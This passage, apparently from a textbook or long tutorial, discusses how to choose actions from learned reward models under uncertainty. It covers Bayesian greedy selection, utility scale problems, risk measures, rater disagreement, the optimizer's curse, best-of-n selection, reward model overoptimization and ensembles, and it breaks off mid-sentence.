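A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over utility functions that expresses what is plausible before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior probability of each function by the probability it gives to the observed comparisons $D$, and rescaling so that the total is 1, gives the posterior. The posterior mean of an action is its average utility under the posterior:

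$$\bar u(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[u(s,a)\mid D].$$

Take any policy $\pi$ that picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. Its expected utility in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,u(s,a)\;\Big|\;D\Big]=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\bar u(s,a)\ \le\ \max_a \bar u(s,a).$$

The equality holds because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. The inequality holds because a weighted average cannot exceed the largest value in it. Always taking the action with the highest posterior mean achieves this maximum, so no policy, including a randomised one, has a higher expected utility.

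The same action minimises expected regret, because the expected regret of $a$ is $\mathbb{E}[\max_b u(s,b)\mid D]-\bar u(s,a)$ and the first term does not depend on $a$.

The greedy policy compares actions only by their mean utility. If one action is certainly worth 1 and another is equally likely to be worth 10.2 or −8, the policy takes the second because its mean is 1.1.

In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, Aouali (2026) proves this for systems that learn from logs of past actions and rewards, such as recommenders. The proof doesn't depend on the form of the data, so it also applies to comparisons. It covers every alternative policy, including pessimism, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate. In simulations, the greedy version of Aouali's method also did better on average than the pessimistic version, as expected, because the test problems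 came from the same prior that the method used. The simulations therefore don't show which version works better when the prior is wrong.

The theorem is consistent with the mathematical guarantees for pessimism. Most of those guarantees describe how a rule performs over random datasets when the true utility is fixed, as Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) explain in *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*. The Bayesian argument instead averages over the possible true utilities, with the dataset held fixed.

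Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, derives the greedy rule from the axioms of rational choice. Under these axioms, people who are unsure of their preferences should treat the average of their possible utility functions as their actual one. In a single decision, their uncertainty affects the choice only through this average.

The proof is short because its premises are strong. The estimates must be posterior means, the possible utility functions must share a scale, and expected utility must be the right criterion. There must also be a single utility function to estimate, and no chance to learn more before choosing.

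### Posterior means in the running example

In the running example, the greedy policy chooses B because its maximum-likelihood estimate is 2.20 (9 wins in 10 comparisons), higher than A's 1.39 (80 wins in 100). These estimates are not posterior means, so the proof does not support that choice.

Suppose the prior for each reply's utility is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Before the data arrive, each candidate is then as likely to be worse than R as better, and its true win rate against R lies between 27% and 73% with probability about two-thirds. If a normal curve also stands in for the likelihood, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. The weight on the estimate is the Fisher information, 16 for A and 0.9 for B, and the weight on the prior mean is one over the prior variance, which is 1:

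$$\bar u_A\approx\frac{16\ln 4}{16+1}=1.30,\qquad \bar u_B\approx\frac{0.9\ln 9}{0.9+1}=1.04.$$

The prior pulls both estimates towards 0, an effect known as shrinkage. A's estimate keeps 94% of its value and B's only 47%, so the greedy choice changes to A. The amount of data behind each estimate therefore affects a Bayesian's choice, but only through the posterior means.

The normal approximation is crude for ten comparisons. Integrating the exact posterior numerically gives 1.32 for A and 1.30 for B, which is almost a tie. Slightly different assumptions change the winner:

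| Estimate | A | B | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.39 | 2.20 | B |
| Posterior mean, flat prior | 1.41 | 2.72 | B |
| Posterior mean, prior variance 1, normal approximation | 1.30 | 1.04 | A |
| Posterior peak, prior variance 1 | 1.31 | 1.24 | A |
| Posterior mean, prior variance 1, exact | 1.32 | 1.30 | A |
| Posterior mean, prior variance 1.1, exact | 1.33 | 1.35 | B |

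A flat prior, which treats all utilities as equally plausible, gives B an even higher value than the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the posterior has a long upper tail that raises its mean above its peak. If B had won all ten comparisons, the maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite and the flat prior would give no usable posterior, while the normal prior with variance 1 would still give a mean of about 1.7.

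A fit that penalises large utilities produces the posterior peak. The Laplace approximation, which the Stanford textbook uses for models of this kind, fits a normal curve centred on that peak. For B, the peak is 0.06 below the mean, which is more than the gap between the two replies.

With so little data, the prior determines the choice between A and B. The choice also matters little by the decision-maker's own estimates, since the expected loss from picking the wrong one is only 0.02. A prior helps more when a reply has a very high estimate from only a few comparisons, because high estimates are often partly luck (the optimizer's curse).

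Computing a posterior for a whole neural network is hard. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduced a shortcut, Bayesian REX. It trains a network on ranked recordings of someone playing an Atari game, freezes all but the last layer, and samples that layer's weights in proportion to their posterior probability under the Bradley-Terry model. With 66 preferences, it produced 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

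The developers then trained game-playing agents on the posterior mean of the reward. The agents outscored the best recording in all five games. Compared with agents trained using T-REX, an earlier method that uses a maximum-likelihood reward, they scored higher in three games and lower in two. They scored 5,505 to T-REX's 3,336 in Beam Rider, and 488 to its 587 in Enduro. This is only weak evidence for using the posterior mean, because Bayesian REX also trained its network on additional tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

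### Whether the possible utilities share a scale

Expected expected utility averages an action's utility twice, once over its outcomes and once over the possible utility functions. The second average requires the utility functions to share a common unit. Boutilier (2003) warns in *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* that the resulting decisions depend on how each function is represented.

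An example from Houlding has two options, here X and Y, and two equally likely utility functions:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First function | 2 | 4 |
| Second function | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2 |
| Second function, tripled | 3 | 0 |
| Average after tripling | 2.5 | 2 |

In classical utility theory, multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. Yet tripling the second function changes the best choice from Y to X. Adding a constant to one function wouldn't change the best choice, since it raises every option's average equally.

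Houlding reports that Boutilier's solution is to assume that every possible utility function has the same best and worst outcomes, and to fix the scale by setting their utilities to 1 and 0. This assumption often fails. For example, someone who has never eaten a banana may not know whether it is better than an apple. If those are the only options, which one is best and which is worst depends on which utility function is correct.

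Houlding proposes comparing combinations of an outcome and a taste, such as "a banana, if I turn out to love bananas". A person places each combination on a scale by comparing it with a gamble between the best and the worst combination. This allows for reversed preferences, but the comparisons are hypothetical, because nobody can choose their own tastes.

The Bradley-Terry model appears to avoid the problem, because it ties the size of a utility gap to how often a person chooses the better option. Tripling a utility function therefore changes its predictions, so the original and tripled versions can be tested against data. Every function in the posterior is measured in the same unit, the amount of noise in people's choices, so their average is well defined.

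However, choice noise reflects attention and clarity as well as importance. Suppose a system is equally likely to be serving either of two users. One is careful and chooses reply X 95% of the time, a utility gap of 3, because its formatting is tidier. The other needs the information in reply Y but reads hastily, and chooses Y only 73% of the time, a gap of 1. The average utility gap is $(3-1)/2=1$ in favour of X, even if the hasty user has far more at stake. A common unit of utility is easier to defend when all the possible utility functions describe one person judging one kind of question, since the noise is then more likely to be constant.

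Bayesian REX adds another convention by rescaling every sampled set of weights to length 1. All the sampled reward functions then have the same overall size, however strongly the person may feel. A different convention could change the posterior means and the greedy choice.

### Averages of choice frequencies

Even with a common unit, an average of Bradley-Terry utilities may not be the right thing to maximise. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory, utilities come from choices between gambles. An outcome has utility 0.8 if the person is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best outcome and a 20% chance of the worst. Averaging these utilities is correct by construction, as long as the person's preferences obey the theory's axioms.

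Bradley-Terry utilities are fitted to choice frequencies, without any data on choices between gambles. Averaging them assumes that equal steps in log-odds are equally valuable. A rise in a reply's win rate from 50% to 73% would then be worth as much as a rise from 73% to 88%.

The choice can depend on whether we average utilities or win rates. In the running example with prior variance 1.1, B has the higher mean utility (1.35 against 1.33), but A has the higher mean win rate against R (78.8% against 77.7%). Win rate increases with utility, so the two measures always agree when the utilities are known. Their averages can disagree because win rate flattens out at high utilities, so the chance that B is excellent raises its mean win rate less than its mean utility. Averaging win rates is right if success means that the next user prefers the reply to R. Averaging log-odds, as the mean utility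 does, has no such simple justification.

### The case for looking at the tail

Some researchers keep the posterior but replace the average with a measure of downside risk. Value at risk (VaR) at the 5% level is the value that a policy's utility falls below with probability 5%. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average utility in that worst 5% of cases. In the running example, the 5% VaR is about 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, so a cautious decision-maker picks A without having to determine which of the two nearly equal means is higher.

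The Bayesian REX experiments include a case where the posterior mean fails. The researchers evaluated four partly trained agents and a policy that did nothing. In Beam Rider, doing nothing keeps the game running for almost 100,000 steps, so a learned reward that is slightly positive at every step adds up to a large total. In Breakout, where the do-nothing policy never releases the ball, they also evaluated an agent trained on the most probable reward function.

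| Game and policy | Posterior mean | 5% VaR | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider, best partly trained agent | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 |
| Beam Rider, doing nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout, best partly trained agent | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41.2 |
| Breakout, agent trained on the most probable reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401.0 |
| Breakout, doing nothing | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |

In Beam Rider, ranking policies by posterior mean favours doing nothing, while ranking them by value at risk (VaR) correctly identifies it as the riskiest option. In Breakout, choosing by posterior mean gives the best policy, and choosing by VaR gives one with a tenth of its score. The best recording in the Breakout data had scored only 32, so the data could not rule out that hitting the upper bricks was bad. A policy can therefore have a poor VaR either because it exploits an error in the learned reward or because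 it is better than anything in the data.

These are two games, and the researchers designed the do-nothing policy to exploit the learned reward. When they evaluated recordings of people playing Beam Rider and Enduro well or badly, the mean and the VaR gave the same ranking.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that planning only for the worst possible reward function makes an agent too cautious. A robot might avoid a red patch of floor because it could be lava, or a self-driving car might never merge onto a busy motorway. Their method, BROIL, instead maximises a combination of expected return and CVaR, with an adjustable weight. They chose CVaR over VaR because VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are and is computationally hard to optimise, while CVaR leads to a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. *Policy Gradient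 Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to tasks with continuous states and actions.

The standard reply is that a true von Neumann-Morgenstern utility already includes the person's attitude to risk, so a separate penalty counts it twice. BROIL's own motivating example illustrates this. A car that meets an unfamiliar object on the road should slow down, but a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can carry on. Suppose there is a 1% chance of danger in each case, and that carrying on gains 1 relative to slowing down if there is no danger. If the car loses 1,000 by hitting a dangerous object, carrying on has an expected utility of $0.99-10=-9.01$, so the car slows down. If the vacuum cleaner loses only 2 in its worst case, carrying on has an expected utility of $0.99-0.02=0.97$, so it carries on. Maximizing expected utility therefore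 makes only the car cautious, without a separate risk penalty.

This reply is much weaker for Bradley-Terry utilities. A gap of 1,000 would require people to choose the worse option with odds of $e^{-1000}$, and nobody is that consistent. If annotators prefer avoiding the collision 99.9% of the time, the gap is only about 7. Carrying on then has an expected utility of $0.99-0.07=0.92$, so the greedy policy drives on. Choice frequencies compress the difference between bad and catastrophic outcomes. A tail criterion can roughly correct for this, but it penalises uncertainty about harmless matters in the same way as uncertainty about dangerous ones. Asking people directly about risky choices would address the compression itself.

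Philosophers also dispute the reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. By contrast, the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* argues that a good decision rule should consider every possible outcome and weigh each in proportion to its probability. Pure CVaR does not meet this requirement because it ignores outcomes outside the tail.

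It also matters whether the tail is that of utility or regret. Petrik and colleagues use regret, and seek the policy with the smallest level $\epsilon$ that regret stays below with, say, 95% probability. An uncertain action might turn out to be much better than the others, in which case avoiding it would cause large regret. They prove that penalising uncertainty can therefore raise $\epsilon$.

It can also favour randomising. Suppose two actions have equal posterior means, and the difference between their utilities is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. Always taking the same action keeps regret below 1.64 with 95% probability. Picking each action half the time gives an average regret of half the size of the difference, whichever action is better, which stays below 0.98 with 95% probability. The expected regret is 0.40 in both cases, consistent with the Bayesian proof. Randomising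 helps only when the policy faces the same choice many times, since a single choice carries the full regret of whichever action is taken.

### Disagreement among raters

So far the comparisons have come from one utility function plus noise. But most preference datasets combine the judgements of many people, who may want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a Bradley-Terry fit learns from such data. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity.

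They prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An option's Borda count is its average probability of beating the options in the set. With $K$ options, and counting a comparison of an option with itself as a half,

$$\text{BC}(a)=\frac1K\sum_b P(a\text{ beats }b).$$

The core of the proof is brief. At the maximum of the likelihood, its slope with respect to each utility is zero, which means that

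$$\sum_b P(a\text{ beats }b)=\sum_b \sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big).$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat u(a)$ for every option, so a higher Borda count goes with a higher fitted utility. The greedy policy therefore picks the Borda winner. (The full proof adds a small penalty on large utilities, which guarantees that a solution exists.)

The Borda winner can be a poor choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose these users make up 80% and each lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information, while the other 20% each gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by $0.2\times10-0.8\times1=1.2$. But the response that includes it wins only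 20% of comparisons, so that response's fitted utility is 1.39 below the alternative's, and the greedy policy leaves the information out.

More comparisons do not help. Increasing them from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the gap from 0.25 to 0.025, but the estimate stays near −1.39. If the low-income users gained only 2, the average benefit would be −0.4 and leaving the information out would be right, yet the comparisons would look the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the highest average utility.

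Besides letting a majority outvote a minority with more at stake, greedy selection can reject an option that the majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank X over Y over Z, and 40% rank Y over Z over X. A majority prefers X to both Y and Z, and X may also have the highest average utility. But Y beats Z every time, which gives Y a higher Borda count than X. The fitted utility of Y is 0.31 above that of X, which implies that X beats Y in 42% of comparisons, when the true figure is 60%. The greedy choice is therefore Y, but it would be X if the data left out Z, which no rater ranks first.

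Raters who know how the fit works may have a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour X claimed to rank Z above Y, Y's Borda count would fall and X would win.

Disagreement between raters is harmless if their differences act like independent random noise with the same distribution for every option, because the fitted utilities then rank the options by average utility under mild assumptions. Problems arise when some options divide people more than others do. Even then, a Borda count prevents people with extreme preferences from dominating the result, because it replaces each person's utility for an option with that option's percentile in their own ranking. Whether those people should have more influence is partly an ethical question.

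### Measuring disagreement and acting on it

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a method that fits a distribution of utilities for each reply rather than a single number. The spread represents hidden context and, unlike the spread of a posterior, does not vanish with more data. They tested the method on a dataset in which half of the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, without giving the model labels to distinguish them. The method detected the conflict, since the replies themselves explained 53% of the variation in utility on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves.

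They then measured how often each model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. One version of the new method did so 32.1% of the time when it ranked replies as usual, but only 13.4% when it ranked them by the bottom 1% of their utility distributions. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% either way, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The cautious ranking works here because a reply needs to do well on both objectives. It suits a developer who wants harmlessness to act as a veto, but it would also let any small group of raters veto a reply that everyone else needs.

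*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average utility a method can lose. It assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model and defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from a reference policy, RLHF maximises the fitted utility, as the greedy policy does. Its distortion is then at least about $\beta$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly utility gaps influence each user's choices. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons, achieves about $\beta/2$, and no method can guarantee better. With a limit on movement from the reference policy, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or have no bound, depending on which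 pairs people compare. These results describe worst cases that the data cannot rule out, so they are little guide to typical losses.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) adds that the Bradley-Terry model can fit each individual's choices but not the group's combined choices. Suppose half the users have utilities of 8, 4 and 0 for three replies, and the other half are indifferent. Across the group, the first reply beats the second in 74% of comparisons, and the second beats the third equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that matched both figures would predict that the first beats the third in 89% of comparisons, but the true figure is 75%.

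The same paper shows that a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, is the only way to combine them that always gives a well-defined best policy. Comparisons determine each person's utilities only up to an added constant. Changing that constant shifts the weighted sum equally for every reply, so the best reply stays the same, but it could change the result of other rules, such as picking the reply that is best for the worst-off person. A weighted sum still requires choosing the weights, which again raises the question of a common unit.

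Sometimes a group has no consistent ranking, as with the three groups of pizza voters. When every pair of toppings appears equally often in the data, their fitted utilities are all equal. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on this tie, a utility function that no voter has. The Stanford textbook describes a von Neumann winner, a random mixture that beats any single option at least half the time. In this example, the mixture picks each topping with probability one-third. The Bayesian proof that randomising never helps does not apply here, because it assumes a utility function to maximise and a group with cyclic preferences has none.

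Asking raters other questions, for example about gambles, or recording who made each judgement would fill some of these gaps. In Breakout, adding two ranked recordings, one from the best agent and one from the do-nothing policy, raised the best agent's 5% VaR from −370 to 289 and ranked the do-nothing policy last on both measures. The Bayesian proof doesn't cover collecting more data, because its last premise is that the decision-maker must choose with the data already in hand.

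## Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

The Bayesian case for greedy choice assumes that the estimates are posterior means, but developers usually use maximum-likelihood estimates without correcting them. Smith and Winkler showed in *The optimizer's curse* (2006) that a decision-maker who does this should expect the chosen action to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased (its errors average to zero). An action can have the highest estimate because it is good or because its error happened to be large and positive, so picking the maximum favours positive errors.

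### From unbiased estimates to a biased winner

Take a single state, and suppose that over the datasets that could have come up, each action's estimate equals its true utility on average. Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest estimate and $a^*$ the truly best one. In every dataset $\hat u(\hat a)\ge\hat u(a^*)$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u(\hat a)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[\hat u(a^*)]\ =\ u^*(a^*)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}[u^*(\hat a)].$$

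The action with the highest estimate has a true utility below that estimate on average, unless the best action always has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler call the average difference the "expected disappointment".

By the same chain, expected disappointment is at least as large as expected regret, $u^*(a^*)-\mathbb{E}[u^*(\hat a)]$. It can be much larger. If all actions are equally good, regret is zero, but expected disappointment is still positive.

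Smith and Winkler give an example with three options whose true values are evenly spaced and whose estimates have normal errors with standard deviation 1:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Probability of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original paper used a faulty simulation and gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1, so the effect fades more slowly than that paper suggested.

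### How large the effect is

Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.85 for three draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. For large $n$ it grows very slowly, roughly like $\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

If 100 actions are equally good and each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation 0.5, the action with the highest estimate looks $2.51\times0.5=1.25$ better than average, even though it is no better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1.25 would mean that people prefer that action to a typical alternative 78% of the time, but they prefer it only 50% of the time.

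Usually the actions do differ. Let $s_u$ be the standard deviation of the true utilities, $s_e$ that of the errors, and let both be normal with mean 0. The estimates then have variance $s_u^2+s_e^2$, and on average a fraction $s_u^2/(s_u^2+s_e^2)$ of any estimate is real. For the winner this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat u(\hat a)]=m_n\sqrt{s_u^2+s_e^2},\qquad \mathbb{E}[u^*(\hat a)]=m_n\frac{s_u^2}{\sqrt{s_u^2+s_e^2}}.$$

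With 100 actions, and a standard deviation of 1 for both the true utilities and the estimation errors, the action with the highest estimate has an average estimated utility of about 3.5 and an average true utility of about 1.8. A random action would average 0, and the best action about 2.5. Greedy selection achieves about 71% of the possible gain, although its estimate is about twice the true utility.

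### Wrong forecasts and wrong choices

In this example, halving every estimate corrects the forecast without changing the ranking, so the errors do not affect which action the decision-maker should pick. Smith and Winkler similarly replace the raw estimates with posterior means, which selection does not bias. This requires knowing how much the true utilities vary. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis treats that spread as unknown and infers it from the estimates themselves, since their variance beyond what noise explains must come from real differences. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post that shares the paper's title, notes that a paper on decision trees published a year after Smith and Winkler's used the same approach.

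The decision-maker can also keep selection from biasing the estimate by picking a winner from half of the comparisons and estimating its utility from the other half. But halving the data doubles the error variance, so the winner in the example has a utility of only 1.45 instead of 1.77. Cross-fitting reduces this loss by alternating which parts of the data are used for selection and which for estimation. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections for randomised experiments, including in simulations calibrated to an online testing platform. The uncorrected estimate did best when the options differed a lot, and cross-fitting did best when they were similar.

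Unequal noise is more harmful because it changes which reply the policy picks. In the running example, A beat the baseline R in 80 of 100 comparisons. Suppose annotators also compare ten other replies with R, ten times each, and that each of these truly beats R only 70% of the time. The probability that at least one wins nine or ten comparisons is 80%. The greedy policy then picks it over A and loses 0.54 in utility, if A's true win rate is 80%. With 100 comparisons for each of the ten, the probability that at least one overtakes A would be only about 9%.

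Suppose 100 actions have true utilities with standard deviation 1, and the errors in their estimates have standard deviation 0.5 for half of the actions and 2 for the other half. The action with the highest raw estimate is nearly always from the noisy half. Its estimate is about 5, but its true utility averages about 1. The action with the highest posterior mean is nearly always from the precise half, and its true utility averages about 2. Shrinkage therefore roughly doubles the average utility of the chosen action here, whereas it added nothing when the noise was equal.

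### Heavy-tailed errors

With normal errors of equal variance, a higher score always implies a higher expected utility. This fails if very large errors are too common. Suppose the true utilities are normal with standard deviation 1, but the errors follow a standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. About 3% of the errors are then above 10, whereas a true utility of 10 practically never occurs. A score of 2.5 implies an expected utility of 0.75, but a score of 10 implies only 0.20, because it is almost certainly the result of a large error. The action with the highest of 100 scores has an average true utility of about 0.06, hardly more than a random pick. Someone who knew the shape of the errors would ignore the extreme scores and take an action that scored about 2.5.

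Rare but gross errors also make harder selection counterproductive. Suppose a reward model scores replies exactly, except that one reply in a thousand, good or bad, gets a score of 10. The true utility of the highest-scoring reply then depends on the number of replies as follows:

| Replies compared | Chance that at least one has a false score | Average true utility of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 |
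| 100 | 10% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

Enlarging the pool adds better replies up to a point, but a large enough pool almost certainly contains a reply with a falsely high score. Greedy selection then picks that reply, which is in effect a random one.

### Best-of-n as greedy choice

In best-of-$n$, the number of candidate replies determines how strongly the greedy policy selects. Researchers often express this strength as a KL divergence, which here measures how much the probability distribution of the replies that best-of-$n$ returns differs from that of the language model alone (the reference policy).

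The formula follows from ranking replies by the share $v$ of the reference policy's replies that score lower. For a single sampled reply, $v$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ its density is $nv^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ replies can be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all score lower. Therefore

$$\text{KL}=\int_0^1 nv^{n-1}\ln\big(nv^{n-1}\big)\,dv=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

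The formula gives a divergence of 0.19 for $n=2$, 3.6 for $n=100$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$. The derivation assumes that ties never occur, so the true divergence is lower if the model often repeats a reply. The formula doesn't depend on the reward model's quality, so the divergence is the same for a useless reward model as for a perfect one.

If scores were perfect and normally distributed, the gain from best-of-$n$ would be $m_n$ standard deviations, which is close to $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ (for $n=100$, $m_n$ is 2.51 and $\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$ is 2.69). A plot of reward against $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ would then be nearly straight, so any downward bend reflects errors in the reward model.

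### Overoptimization experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured that bend in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then selected replies by proxy score and checked the gold scores of those replies.

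As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is overoptimization. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, a simple curve fitted the average gain in gold score from best-of-$n$:

$$G(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ controls the decline. The gain peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. If $\alpha$ were 1 and $\beta$ were 0.2, the gain would peak at a KL of 6.25, or about 1,400 candidates, and return to zero at about 200 billion candidates. If the curve holds, best-of-$n$ is therefore more likely to waste computation and lose part of its gain than to do worse than no selection.

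Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data with $n$ up to 1,000, then tested its predictions for $n$ up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve, $d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$, fitted best, and the policy moved much further in KL for the same improvement.

$\beta$ decreased smoothly as the proxy model got larger. More data also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size performed barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it. The size of the language model that wrote the replies mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its replies were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost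 the same KL.

Gao and colleagues point out that normal errors cannot explain the fall in gold score, because such errors only make the gain smaller than the proxy predicts. They attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. This is closer to the example with false scores than to the one with normal noise.

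The experiments leave out the error that arises when annotators choose something other than what they want. Human labels would add this error to those the proxies make in imitating the gold model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train no separate reward model. The study used win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true reward. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. Correcting for reply length did not remove the problem.

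### Scores from several reward models

A single reward model gives no indication of which of its high scores are errors. An ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same task, gives some indication, because the members may disagree where the data leave the score open. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining $k$ scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$ for a reply:

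$$\text{mean}=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \text{worst case}=\min_i r_i,\qquad \text{penalised}=\text{mean}-\lambda\cdot\text{variance}.$$

The variance is that of the $k$ scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In the following example with $\lambda=0.5$, one of five members greatly overrates the second reply:

| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reply | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
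| Second reply | 6.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 2.40 | 1.5 | 0.78 |

A greedy policy based on the mean picks the second reply, and one based on either of the other scores picks the first.

Before taking a minimum or a median, developers have to deal with the arbitrary offset in each member's scores for a prompt. If one member adds 10 to all its scores for a prompt, it will never supply the minimum, so it effectively drops out of the ensemble. The offset doesn't change the ranking by mean score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved the problem by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

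Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and up to 12,500 candidates per prompt. In some runs, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed used in training.

With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. Selecting by the worst case or the penalised score did not lead to overoptimization in either setting, but selecting by the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles of four members worked about as well as ensembles of five, while ensembles of three were noticeably worse.

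These gains are large partly because the test was severe. The proxies were tiny, the labels very noisy in the second setting, and the number of candidates far higher than most applications would use. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human preference data and with at most 64 candidates. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often the selected summary beat one from the unaided model, as judged by a larger reward model:

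| Reward model used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. A separate language model, which was not trained on the preference data, also favoured ensembles over single models.

In this study, the mean usually did as well as the cautious scores or better, and the minimum generally did worse. These results probably differ from those of Coste and colleagues because selection was weaker. Few of 64 candidate replies will have an extreme error in one ensemble member's score, so a penalty for disagreement between members mostly discards information, whereas 12,500 candidates include enough such replies for one to be selected.

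An ensemble requires considerable compute because every member must do its own scoring. If the members have different pretraining, the most compute-intensive stage of training must be repeated too. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for measures of uncertainty that need less compute and work with a single, already trained reward model.

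### Errors that all members share

Averaging the scores of an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between members. If each member's error has a shared part with variance $c$ and an individual part with variance $w$, the error of the mean score over $k$ members has variance $c+w/k$, which never falls below $c$.

In the example with 100 actions, the winner was worth 1.77 when the error variance was 1. Averaging the estimates of five ensemble members with independent errors would raise that to 2.29. If the members share half of the error variance, averaging five would raise it only to 1.98, and averaging an unlimited number to 2.05. A penalty on the variance between members can't correct the shared error either, because that error doesn't make them disagree.

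Eisenstein and colleagues varied the random seeds to test how much reward models in an ensemble share errors. They pretrained five language models from scratch and trained five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But reward models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about the best of 16 replies, and they rated each other's top choices much lower than reward models with the same pretraining did. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore give high ratings to each other's mistaken choices.

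Different pretraining was not enough to remove the shared errors. When the researchers trained policies by reinforcement learning against the ensembles, several habits grew far beyond anything in the preference data:

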